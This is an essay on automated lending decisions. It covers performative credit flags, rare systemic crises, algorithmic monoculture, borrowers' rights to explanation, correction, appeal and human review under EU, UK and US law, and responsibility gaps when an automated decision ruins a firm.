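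*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats publishing a forecast as an intervention, and lenders could measure the effect by doing the same. Suppose a credit agency withheld 140 of its 1,140 flags, chosen at random. About 20 of those 140 firms would fail, compared with about 400 of the 1,000 whose flags lenders saw. The difference between 14% and 40% is the damage done by the flags. A single bank couldn't run this test, because most of the damage depends on what other lenders do. The agency would also have to explain to its clients why it withheld the flags on 20 firms that failed.

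A cheaper remedy is to change what happens after a flag. If a flag led to a visit and a standstill among creditors instead of an exit, some of the failing firms might recover. If half of the 160 did, and no sound firm failed, only 80 of the 1,140 flagged firms would fail, so just 7% of the flags would look right. A bank that ranks models by how often their warnings come true would therefore prefer the original system, even though it closed 294 sound firms and the new one saved 80 failing ones.

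Human auditors can also harm a firm by doubting it, and rumours ruined firms long before credit scores existed, but automation can spread an unfounded judgment further and faster. A loan officer's unfounded pessimism usually affects only the loans she handles, while a credit score can reach every subscriber on the same day. Automated agents with the power to act could respond to the score before the firm's owner has heard about it.

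### One crisis in 43 years

Past cases are most useful when the future resembles them. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) explain why they are a poor guide to a systemic crisis, when much of the financial system gets into trouble at once. The paper is about financial authorities' use of AI, but most of its reasons apply to lenders too.

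An automated lending system may have no crisis in its data to learn from, because crises are rare. A typical OECD country has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43. If crisis years came at random, a lender with twenty years of records would have a 62% chance of having no crisis in them. Even millions of loans wouldn't make up for this, because they would all come from the same calm economy. Pooling records from all 38 OECD countries would give about 18 crisis years over the same period, but many of them would belong to the same international crisis.

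Crises also differ in their details, although Danielsson and Uthemann find the same three weaknesses behind all of them: financial institutions borrow too much, everyone rushes for safe, easily sold assets under stress, and nobody knows who else is in trouble. Past crises are useful for learning these general patterns. But a lender needs to know which loans will go bad, and that depends on details that are new each time. Before 2008, few people were watching how banks packaged risky US mortgages into complex securities and which parts of them the banks kept. Only afterwards was it obvious that this was the information that mattered. An authority that had known where to look would have acted earlier, so most of the crises that do happen come from risks nobody was looking for.

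Having the system monitor every possible danger isn't a solution. Danielsson and Uthemann expect that this would produce a huge number of warnings, most of them false, and that acting on them could discourage worthwhile risks.

Their third reason is that people change their behaviour. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. If borrowers learn that a model reacts when debts exceed four times earnings, some will delay purchases or bring forward sales to stay under the limit on the reporting date, and the ratio will become a less reliable measure of their financial health. Behaviour changes faster under stress. Danielsson and Uthemann distinguish risks that a statistician can measure from past prices from risks that arise when institutions react to each other. The second kind is visible only when everyone is trying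 to protect themselves.

The manufacturer's bank considers itself safe because the building, machines and stock would sell for €3 million, which covers its €2.8 million loan. That estimate comes from ordinary years, when a bankrupt firm's machines sell easily. In a crisis, other banks are selling similar machines and the likely buyers can't borrow. If the assets sell for only €2 million, the bank loses €800,000 on an exit that its system had rated risk-free. It would have done better to wait, and so would many of the banks selling at the same time.

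Experience doesn't protect people from this problem. With only one crisis in 43 years, most loan officers will see no more than one in their career, and they may prepare for a repeat of it. They can discuss what has changed since then, but this gives them less of an advantage over systems built on language models, which can read today's news and have been trained on accounts of far more crises than any banker has lived through. Most of those accounts explain crises with hindsight, however, and Danielsson and Uthemann warn that AI can give confident advice on questions for which it has almost no relevant data.

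Lenders can test what the system would do if a third of all customers paid three months late, or if machines sold for half their usual price, and see whether it would try to close every firm at once. They can also make it stop deciding when its inputs move far outside the range of its training data, but that rule would send staff thousands of files in the month when they have the least time for them. Danielsson and Uthemann want systems to report how reliable their conclusions are. They also recommend that authorities run several systems from different suppliers, trained on different data, so that the systems don't all share the same blind spot.

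### The same refusal everywhere

When lenders use the same model, they wrongly refuse the same people, so more good applicants can be left with nowhere to borrow even if the model makes fewer mistakes than the loan officers it replaces. Suppose the officers at two banks each wrongly refuse 12% of good applicants, and their mistakes are unrelated. Of 1,000 good applicants, about 14 are refused by both banks. Then both banks adopt the same model, which wrongly refuses only 8%. Each bank now refuses fewer good applicants, but the number refused by both rises from about 14 to 80.

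In 2021 the computer scientists Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled this worry, known as algorithmic monoculture, mathematically. In their model, as Hedden and Raghavan summarise it, two employers take turns to hire from the same pool. Each does better using a shared ranking that is more accurate than its own, whatever the other does. But if both use it, the people they hire can be worse on average than if each had relied on its own judgement, because the second employer just takes the next name on the list instead of bringing a fresh opinion about the remaining candidates. Hedden and Raghavan add that the loss in this model is modest and arises only under particular conditions.

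Buying from different suppliers may not be enough to avoid the problem. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes 2022 work by Bommasani and co-authors that measured how often separate systems reject the same individuals. The results support the idea that shared components or training data make such overlap more likely. Two lenders could therefore buy differently branded models and still refuse the same stallholder because both models learned from the same credit records. Yet there are usually many equally accurate models that disagree about particular people, so a person whom every lender refuses might have been accepted if the industry had settled on different ones.

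The philosophers Creel and Hellman consider this wrong even if the excluded people have nothing else in common, such as race or sex. According to Hedden and Raghavan, Creel argues in later work that the people a shared system shuts out could reasonably object to it if a cheap alternative would shut out fewer people. She prefers that each firm add some randomness to its own decisions.

Hedden and Raghavan think the critics have exaggerated the harm. Their main objection is that sharing a ranking changes who goes without a job, but not how many people do. If 90 employers each have one job and 100 people apply, ten people end up without a job whether or not the employers share a ranking. They argue that credit is similar, because lenders have roughly a fixed amount of money to lend.

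They are right about a guarantee scheme with a fixed budget, but less so about ordinary consumer credit. The lender in the earlier example approves everyone whose chance of default is below 11.1%, and a bank that finds more such applicants can usually raise the money to lend to them. Hedden and Raghavan accept that with such a fixed cut-off, separate models let more people through. So the two-bank example, in which 80 good applicants lose access instead of 14, is probably closer to what happens with credit cards and small loans.

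But second chances also go to people who shouldn't get them. If five lenders each wrongly approve 10% of the applicants who will default, and their mistakes are unrelated, 41% of those applicants can get a loan from at least one lender. If all five use the same model, only 10% can, and some of those refused avoid a debt that would have ruined them. A shared model also makes it easier for successful applicants to compare loans, since anyone accepted by one lender can expect offers from the rest and take the cheapest.

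Human mistakes aren't independent, either. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent. Even without software, loan officers who share such a prejudice can shut someone out of every bank in town.

Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about learning most convincing. Suppose lenders start lending to a new kind of business, and the first few loans happen to go badly. If all lenders share one system, it gives such businesses low ratings and nobody lends to them again, which is the missing outcomes problem across a whole market. If lenders keep separate records, some will have had better luck and will keep lending, and eventually everyone can see that the loans are good. Hedden and Raghavan proved that when each decision-maker always picks what looks best at the time, a shared pool of experience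 is more likely than separate ones to miss the better of two options over a long enough period.

Competition might correct some of this, because a lender can profit by finding good borrowers whom everyone else refuses. But the lender has to depart from the consensus to do so, and early tests suggest that language models may be bad at this. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites experiments by Ballestero and colleagues in which people learned to choose differently from one another when they were rewarded for it, while language models kept making similar choices. In the paper's own study of a freight market, language models acting as customers agreed extremely closely on the first day, but how long the agreement lasted depended on how prices, capacity and ratings responded. Neither test involved loans, and a bank could instruct its agents to look for overlooked borrowers, but it would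 have to do so deliberately.

Combining several models into one can help more than keeping them separate. Hedden and Raghavan simulated employers choosing among 1,000 candidates. The employers chose best when they shared a ranking that averaged all their separate estimates, almost as well when each used its own ranking, and worst when they all relied on a single estimate. Banks could in principle pool their assessments the same way, but they would have to keep paying for separate assessments and share them with competitors. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that such pooling is practical.

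For a firm that already has loans, the danger is that its lenders leave together. Gong (2026) argues in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* that the risk to the financial system depends less on how intelligent AI agents are than on how they are distributed, connected and governed, including how much they resemble one another. Suppose a sound firm has four lenders and can survive as long as one of them stays, and each lender has a 30% chance of wrongly deciding to leave. The chance that all four leave is 0.8% if they judge independently, but 30% if they all rely on the same agent reading the same accounts.

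## What is owed to the people and firms a decision is about?

Even a system that makes better decisions than loan officers on average will wrongly refuse some applicants. Those applicants might claim a right to a reason for the decision, a chance to correct the facts or contest the outcome, or a decision by a human. The case for letting them correct the facts is the strongest, because it costs little and people seem to be good at it. A general right to a human decision is the hardest to defend, although the case for it is much stronger when someone has to weigh jobs against debts. Most of the relevant law protects only natural persons, so a company that loses its credit because of a model's decision can often demand very little.

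In the earlier example, a model gave a stallholder a 15% chance of default, partly because of one missed payment, and the lender refused everyone above 11.1%. If the lender owes her a reason, it has to tell her that the missed payment counted against her. If she may correct the facts, she can show that she paid on time. If she may contest the outcome, she can admit she missed the payment but argue that it means little because she was in hospital that month. If she has a claim to a human decision, a person at the lender has to decide her application.

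### A reason

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a model to identify poorly performing teachers and used its results to help decide whom to dismiss. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Vredenburgh, in *The right to explanation* (2022), uses this case to argue that people are owed explanations because they have to look after their own interests in institutions they can't realistically avoid. She calls this "informed self-advocacy", which includes having a say in the rules, planning around them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes. Her argument applies equally to opaque bureaucracies and opaque programs.

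In the made-up model, the stallholder would have got her loan if she had not missed the payment, if she had been in business two years longer, or if she had owed 12% of her yearly income instead of 50%. From those facts she can learn how to pass next time. Vredenburgh wants lenders to explain also what generally helps people repay, so that applicants improve their finances and not just their scores. She also wants lenders to state the rule and the reasons for it, since someone who doesn't know why a missed payment matters will find it hard to object.

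The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) distinguishes two ways a decision can be arbitrary. An institution can apply its rules inconsistently, or the rules themselves can lack a good justification. Software mostly prevents inconsistency, but it can hide a lack of justification. If a bank automates a rule its staff wrote, someone had to defend that rule at some point. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model trained to predict an outcome gets its rule from maximising accuracy alone. The bank may then be able to justify the rule only by saying that it predicts well.

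Bank staff may not look for a better reason on their own. *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School, in which participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans using an AI system's risk predictions. According to Harvard D3, participants avoided explanations that might have confronted them with discrimination and their own pursuit of profit. When Chan replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details, participants' financial incentives barely affected how often they avoided explanations. This is a reason to give the right to an explanation to applicants, who have more to gain from asking.

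One practical objection to requiring explanations is that a simple one may omit what mattered, a complete one may be useful only to people who can afford an expert, and a personal one for every applicant would be expensive. Vredenburgh answers that decision-makers need only describe their rules in general terms, and that free experts could help people use the descriptions. A one-sentence description of the method is enough to reveal the mistake in her example, an Australian program for detecting welfare overpayments. The program assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly across the year, so seasonal workers appeared to have earned too much while they were on benefits.

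Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right to one. They think other measures usually protect people better. For example, an audit of 100,000 decisions can reveal a bias that no single refusal letter would show. Cordasco and Véliz also argue that when nobody can list the right criteria in advance, explanations that people can trust and check make decisions less accurate, whether a person or an AI system decides. They conclude that self-advocacy alone can't support a general right to an explanation, though legality, fairness or trust may still require one.

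For ordinary loans, choosing a model that is easier to explain seems to lose little accuracy. In the mortgage study by Fuster and colleagues, the random forest was only slightly more accurate than a logistic regression, which is much easier to explain. Cordasco and Véliz's objection is more serious for the steel-fittings manufacturer, because nobody could list in advance everything that might save the company.

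### Do explanations help people spot errors?

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) tested this in an online experiment with 8,860 adults. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) showed each participant five hypothetical credit applications, each with the lender's decision and an explanation of how an algorithm had helped to make it. Participants imagined they were the applicant, chose whether to accept or challenge each decision, and earned money for correct answers.

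Of the five decisions, one was a correct approval, one was a correct refusal, and three were wrongful refusals. In the first wrongful refusal, the algorithm used a debt collection record that the applicant didn't have. In the second, it relied entirely on one debt collection record and left out an income of £180,000. In the third, it left out relevant facts such as an income of £280,000.

Belton and colleagues randomly gave each participant one of four types of explanation. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, including data it hadn't used, with their sources and the averages for past applicants. The second listed only the facts the algorithm had used, with their importance and effect. The third added the sources and averages for those facts. The fourth added the exact decision rule. In an example from the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), the rule was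 to accept anyone with no debt collection cases and no late payments in the past two years.

| Share of participants who | All data | Facts used | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the correct approval | 96% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Accepted the correct refusal | 94% | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| Caught the false record | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Caught the reliance on one fact | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
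| Caught the failure to consider relevant facts | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

Participants who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident but were worse at judging its decisions. Belton and colleagues suggest that these participants checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule instead of asking whether the rule made sense. Participants who saw all the data accepted the correct refusal about as often as everyone else, so they weren't simply more suspicious.

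However, three of the four refusals in the test were wrong, so participants who suspected a refusal was wrong were unusually likely to be right. A participant who accepted the approval and challenged every refusal would have scored 80%, while the group averages ranged from 75% to 82%. The experiment also had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether a poor explanation is better than none. It tested only part of Vredenburgh's proposal, because participants who saw the rule saw no reasons for it. The results are a good argument against assuming that sending people the rule alone protects them.

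### A chance to correct the facts

More than nine in ten participants in every group caught the false record. Real applicants know their own history, so they may do even better, but only if the lender shows them what it has on file.

Errors of this kind can be disastrous. Wang and colleagues describe a Dutch algorithm that wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often because of incorrect data, and left them without recourse. Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) recounts how an automated background check cost an Arkansas woman federal housing assistance. The error was discovered only when one person took the trouble to look into the result.

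The lender usually benefits from a correction too. If the missed payment on the stallholder's record belongs to someone with a similar name, her chance of default is 8%. She gets the loan, and the lender can expect to make about €112 on it.

One objection to letting people correct their records is that they report only the errors that hurt them. Suppose 40 of 1,000 files contain a false missed payment and another 40 omit a real one. If the first 40 applicants correct their files and the others stay silent, all the remaining errors make borrowers look safer than they are. Some people will also dispute records that are true, so the lender has to check each claim. These are reasons for lenders to audit their own data, but they don't justify refusing someone because of a record she can prove is false.

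For some decisions, a chance to correct the facts is useless unless it comes before the decision is carried out. If an automated tool records a customer's late payment to a manufacturer as a cancelled order, the owner could correct the mistake in one phone call before the bank acts. Once the bank has called in the manufacturer's loan and suppliers have stopped delivering, the same call may not save the firm.

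### A chance to contest the outcome

A decision can be bad even when the data are correct, as with the applicant who earned £180,000. No lender can foresee every circumstance, and the applicant may be the only person who knows what the model left out. A successful challenge can also expose a fault that affects many other people.

But appeals can add errors as well as remove them. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives a hypothetical case in which most of the parents who challenge exam grades are wealthy and their children's low grades are correct. If fallible reviewers raise some of those grades, the total number of errors rises. Or suppose a lender refuses 30 people wrongly and 170 rightly, and a reviewer overturns 60% of the wrong refusals she sees and 10% of the right ones. If everyone appeals, she corrects 18 errors and makes 17. If only 10 of the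 wrongly refused appeal, along with 100 of the rightly refused, she corrects 6 and makes 10. The article therefore favours reviewing the performance of the whole system. That would help future applicants, but the stallholder would still have no loan this season, so it can't fully replace an individual appeal.

Appeals also take time. Wang and colleagues argue that giving people a proper way to contest decisions cancels the efficiency gains that made automation attractive. They studied eight systems, including that of the US lending platform Upstart, which claims to fully automate more than 70% of its loans. In ordinary lending, though, a lender could still keep most of the time saved. If it refuses 200 of 1,000 applicants, half of those refused appeal and each appeal takes half an hour, the appeals take 50 hours, compared with 500 hours to assess all 1,000 applications by hand at the same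 pace.

Wang and colleagues identify seven flaws in systems that predict people's futures in order to make decisions about them, including the cost of appeals, imperfect stand-ins for what the institution cares about, and training data that don't match the people being judged. They consider any such system illegitimate unless its developer can show that it avoids these flaws. That seems to conflict with the view that a bank needs a good reason to keep using loan officers who make more mistakes than an automated system. A lender can satisfy both demands with evidence like the randomised comparison at the US car lender, provided it tests its own system and measures what borrowers lose as well as what it earns. It should also apply this test to its human process, which would often fail too.

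### A decision by a human being

Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms aren't ready to handle, and may never be. Automated systems also tend to rely on what can be counted, which can change the nature of the decision. A person can learn that a stallholder missed a payment because she was caring for her dying mother, and understand why that matters. A refusal may also be easier to accept from someone who has listened.

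Huq examines four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the lack of individual consideration, and wider effects on society. He concludes that none supports a general right and instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would include protections for privacy, equality and due process. Insisting on human decisions can do harm. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes. After people took over the decisions, the city found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

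Huq also argues that the dispute is really about when people are involved, since they take part in automated decisions too. MYbank's staff, for example, build its models. Someone who demands a human decision usually wants a person to review her case afterwards, and it is uncertain whether that person would correct many errors.

Huq writes about decisions by the state, but his limits on automation would also leave some economic decisions to people. He would not use machines where no suitable outcome can be predicted, or where a decision involves ethical judgement. Neither limit applies much to a €5,000 loan, but the second often applies to the choice between rescuing and liquidating a firm, because somebody has to decide how much the workers' losses count. For high-risk decisions, *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) similarly opposes AI that largely replaces decision-making and leaves people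 to check its outputs, but it accepts even opaque systems in other roles as long as people can explain the decision.

### What the law gives a refused borrower

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, recognises all four claims to some extent. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A lender can still automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the applicant explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it. If the lender relies on a contract or consent, it must let the applicant express her view, contest the decision and have a person intervene. Human involvement therefore tends to come after the refusal. Since the SCHUFA ruling, Article 22 can also apply to a credit agency if the lender relies heavily on its score.

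Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that lawyers have disagreed about whether the GDPR creates a right to explanation. In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that Article 15 does. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the agency must explain, in a form the person can understand, how it actually used the personal data to reach the result. Sending a complex formula isn't enough, but saying how different data would have changed the result may be. An agency that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the competing interests.

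*An Uninterpretable Right* calls European explanation rights reassuring but misleading, because legal and machine reasoning differ deeply. The FCA results somewhat support this worry, since the participants who learned most about the algorithm were overconfident. But the stallholder doesn't need to understand the whole model to notice that the missed payment isn't hers.

From 20 November 2026, the revised Consumer Credit Directive will give consumers in the EU stronger rights. If a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, consumers can ask for human intervention even if an officer made the final decision. They can also get a clear explanation, give their view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. Lenders that refuse credit must tell the applicant about automated processing and how to contest the result. The directive covers only people who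 borrow for private purposes, so the stallholder, who is borrowing for her business, still has to rely on the GDPR.

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk. Providers and lenders will have duties including data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Borrowers can hardly rely on this right before the high-risk rules take effect.

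In the United States, a lender that refuses credit has to give specific reasons or tell the applicant she can ask for them. It can't just say her score was too low, but it doesn't have to explain how each factor counted against her. Individuals can dispute errors in their credit reports, but federal credit law gives them no general right to contest a correct but harsh decision, or to have a person decide.

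The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the UK's version of Article 22, giving lenders more freedom to automate significant decisions, with tighter limits if they use sensitive data such as health records. Lenders must still tell people about these decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Belton and colleagues note that the FCA has no specific rule requiring lenders to explain how AI determines creditworthiness, although its general rules require firms to communicate in a way customers can understand.

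### What a company can demand

These laws divide borrowers in ways that have little to do with how much a decision can hurt them.

| Rule | Consumer | Sole trader borrowing for a business | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU consumer credit rights, from 20 November 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| AI Act rules on credit scoring, from 2 December 2027 | Yes | Yes | No |
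| UK rules on automated decisions | Yes | Yes | No |
| US right to reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes, with exceptions |

If the stallholder registers a company and applies for the same €5,000 through it, she loses most of the protection European law gives her as a borrower. She keeps her rights over her own data, so if the lender also checks her personal credit record, she can ask what it holds about her. An owner who guaranteed the manufacturer's debts is in a similar position, though it is less clear whether a decision to call in the manufacturer's loan counts as a decision about the owner.

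Companies do have some rights under less familiar rules. The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation obliges banks to explain their rating decisions to corporate loan applicants on request, in writing if asked. If the manufacturer applies for new terms, it can use this rule to learn why its rating fell. If the bank calls in the loan instead, the manufacturer may not count as an applicant. French law is better suited to that situation. A bank that ends a firm's open-ended credit, such as an overdraft, must normally give at least 60 days' written notice, and its reasons if the firm asks. It can skip the notice if the firm's position is hopeless or it has committed serious misconduct.

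US law also gives companies a right to reasons, although a business with revenue above $1 million generally has to request them in writing. But the rule excludes action a lender takes because a borrower has defaulted or fallen behind on that account. The manufacturer missed an instalment, so an American bank could call in its loan without giving these reasons. The firm would have to rely on the loan contract, which may give it a few days to fix a breach.

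None of these rules entitles a company to a human decision. A large borrower can bargain for one by asking for a named contact, a meeting before any demand, or more time to fix a breach. Small companies rarely have that much bargaining power with a bank.

### Does a firm have claims of its own?

The law can treat companies differently from people without being unfair to them if companies have no moral claims of their own. A company can own property and break promises, but it can't feel humiliated by a refusal or worry about its debts. Even philosophers who regard organisations as real agents may accept that companies have no such claims. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that groups can have beliefs and goals that differ from those of their members, but that a group's rights should depend on what is good for individuals.

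We can see why this is plausible by comparing the manufacturer, which has 120 employees, with a shell company that has no staff and holds a rich investor's spare cash. If both have the same debts and receive the same unexplained demand from a bank, the manufacturer's case seems much more serious. A claim that belonged to companies as such would be equally strong in both cases.

The bank may still owe the manufacturer something, because the owners need reasons in order to plan, and suppliers and workers lose if the bank acts on false data. Vredenburgh's argument applies well to them, since a small manufacturer can't realistically avoid borrowing, and its owners and staff can't protect their interests if nobody explains the decision. Often only the company can ask for an explanation on their behalf. Limiting rights to natural persons therefore leaves out many people who depend on a company.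 Wang and colleagues' critique also leaves them out, because it covers only decisions about individuals.

The arguments for giving companies weaker rights are convincing for a multinational, but less so for the stallholder's new company, especially if the lender has made her guarantee the loan. Owners choose to form a company and usually get limited liability in return. Large companies have lawyers and can move to another lender. Explanations can also help a dishonest borrower make its accounts look better. These arguments don't apply to the machinist, because she didn't choose the company's legal form.

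If the bank gave the machinist its reasons directly, word could spread that it considers the firm hopeless, and the firm could fail as a result. French law bars third parties from obtaining the bank's reasons for this reason. But if only the owners hear them, they may hide a problem from the workers until it is too late for them to look for other jobs. A bank could tell the firm in confidence what its decision relies on and give it a few days to respond before sending the demand. This would give the machinist some protection if the bank is relying on a false record, but not if the record is true and the owner hides it from her.

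## Who answers when an automated decision ruins someone?

Suppose nobody corrects the false record in time. The bank's system calls in the steel-fittings manufacturer's loan because a late payment appears in its data as a cancelled order, and the firm closes. Somebody could nearly always have prevented an error like this, and regulators will usually expect the bank to answer for it first. It is much less certain that the bank must pay for the damage, and the people who depended on the firm may have no legal claim.

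People who ask for accountability can mean four things. The owner wants the bank to explain why it called in the loan. The machinist may want someone to take the blame. The suppliers want compensation, and other borrowers want the bank to fix the fault before it closes their firms too. Getting one of these doesn't guarantee the others. A bank can pay a settlement without admitting fault, or dismiss a manager but leave the faulty data in place. An engineer can fix the fault without learning that it closed a factory.

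Compensation is hard to calculate even if everyone agrees that the bank made a mistake. If the manufacturer was certain to recover, closing it cost its creditors and owners €3 million. If its chance of recovery was 70%, waiting was worth €4.8 million and closure brought in €3 million, so the loss was €1.8 million. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so a court would have to choose between such estimates. A court may never have to calculate the loss, because the missed instalment alone entitled the bank to end the loan.

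### From the data supplier to the board

Five parties contributed to the bank's demand. A data supplier, which sells payment records to banks, recorded the late payment as a cancelled order. A software vendor's model weighs cancelled orders heavily, so the firm's rating fell and the recommendation changed from "extend" to "exit". The bank lets the system send the demand once a manager approves it, and the manager did. Two years earlier, the board had decided to use the system for loans of this size.

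| Party | Knew | Controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Some of its records are wrong, but not which | Its own checks, and how fast it corrects a record |
| Vendor | How much weight the model gives a cancelled order | The model's design and the warnings that come with it |
| Bank | A wrong record can close a sound firm | Whether to hear the borrower before acting |
| Manager | The recommendation and a one-page summary | Approval, with ten minutes for each file |
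| Board | Yearly totals of exits and losses | The system's authority and the budget for checks |

None of them knew that this record was false. But suppose the system reviews 10,000 firms a year, one record in 500 is wrong, and one in 20 of those wrong records changes the recommendation to "exit". Twenty firms a year will have a wrong record, and the bank should expect to call in about one of their loans by mistake. If it calls in 300 loans a year, a half-hour call to each borrower would take 150 hours in total and probably catch most of these errors. The bank and its board could have worked this out and ordered the calls, but the manager had neither the figures nor the time.

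The supplier also deserves some blame if it knew that its codes were unreliable and kept selling the records. So does the vendor if it told banks that they didn't need to check the model's output.

### When nobody seems to be at fault

A responsibility gap occurs when someone seems to be to blame for a harm, but no person meets the usual conditions for blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People are normally to blame for what a machine does only if they could have foreseen and prevented it. A program that keeps learning after release may follow rules that nobody wrote or can predict. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that no one will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

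The manufacturer's closure doesn't fit that description, because the bank could foresee wrong records and prevent most of the harm. In a harder version, an AI agent writes to the late-paying customer, who replies that the fittings are "on hold until the new hall opens", and the agent treats this as a cancellation. It has handled thousands of similar replies correctly, and no test included that phrase. Nobody could have foreseen this mistake, but the bank still chose to let the agent act on its reading of an email without asking the firm. If the bank had asked the firm and tested the agent well, but still closed a sound business, there might be nobody to blame. That would be a real gap in responsibility, but the same gap exists when an honest and careful loan officer misjudges a firm.

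Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci split the problem into four in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). There may be nobody to blame (culpability). Nobody may be able to explain the decision to the people it hurt (moral accountability) or to a court, parliament or regulator (public accountability). And before anything goes wrong, people may not realise that preventing the harm is their job (active responsibility). This last gap caused the most harm in the loan case. The manager assumed that the system had checked the order, the vendor's staff assumed that the bank would, and the supplier sold its records "for information only". Finding someone to blame afterwards couldn't save the firm, but it might have survived if one named person had been responsible for calling the owner.

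In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates such gaps. He sees holding someone responsible as a flexible practice with several parts. People can demand answers from designers and users, and they can also respond to the technology itself, for example by restricting it. The bank could take away the system's authority to end loans, which would protect the next borrower.

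DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, would call this engineering feedback rather than accountability. A loan officer knows while she is deciding that misconduct could end her career, but a model has no career to lose, and the consequences fall on the people around it. He accepts that nobody holds an autopilot accountable and that it is right to hold organisations responsible instead, provided they turn that pressure into checks that work before the system acts. A bank that only expects to be sued one day has not met this condition.

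In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), John Danaher welcomes some responsibility gaps. He argues that some choices wrong somebody whatever one does, and that leaving them to a machine can spare people the toll of making them. This doesn't excuse the bank, since correcting a false record is not such a choice. The argument applies better to a firm with a 30% chance of recovery, where a rescue risks the suppliers' money and a closure eliminates hundreds of jobs. A judge might be relieved to let a system decide. The workers could answer that a judge who dreads closing the firm will look harder for an alternative.

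Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares human operators to the part of a car that crumples to protect the passengers. The operator closest to an accident absorbs the blame, even if she had little control, and the system keeps its reputation. At the bank, the manager with ten minutes for each file would take the blame. Dismissing her would look like a remedy, but the model would still use the same supplier's records.

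### Does delegating to a machine reduce the blame?

Lufthansa's fares rose sharply in 2017 after its rival Air Berlin went bankrupt, and the airline blamed its automated booking system. The head of Germany's competition authority responded that companies can't hide behind algorithms. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested whether companies can avoid blame this way.

The 149 participants at a German university each solved ten logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's bonus. For some, the agent was another participant, and for the rest it was an algorithm that made errors as often as the people in the room. One puzzle, picked at random, decided whether the bonus was paid. The person affected could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units, worth €4, and had to set an amount in advance for each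 possible case. The table gives the average amounts. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if delegating made no difference.

| Agent available | Outcome | Did the task themselves | Delegated | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Success | +20.28 | +20.94 | 0.72 |
| Human | Failure | +7.29 | +8.26 | 0.56 |
| Machine | Success | +23.78 | +27.00 | 0.11 |
| Machine | Failure | +8.53 | +12.96 | 0.04 |

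People who delegated to a machine that then failed got about 44 cents more than people who failed on their own. Delegating to a human brought no clear benefit. Feier and colleagues conclude that decision-makers can shift blame to a machine but not to a person.

The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. With four independent comparisons, there is a 19% chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 by luck alone. Feier and colleagues also don't report a direct test of whether the machine's advantage after a failure was larger than the human agent's. Participants rewarded delegation to the machine by 3.22 units more even when it succeeded, so they may just have approved of using it. Only the remaining 1.21 units could then reflect escaping blame. Participants didn't exploit the effect either, since 56% delegated to the machine and 46% to a human, a difference that could easily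 be chance.

Other research has reached different conclusions. Feier and colleagues cite Bigman and co-authors, who suggest that discrimination by an algorithm causes less outrage than discrimination by a person. They also cite an experiment by Strobel and Kirchkamp in which sharing a decision with a machine didn't significantly change how responsible or guilty people felt.

There is better evidence that delegation changes what people ask for. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nils Köbis and co-authors, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people reported a die roll they had seen, and higher reports paid more. About 95% were honest when they reported the number themselves. About 75% were honest when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to report for them. When they only had to set a goal, on a scale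 from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, no more than about 16% asked for honest reports.

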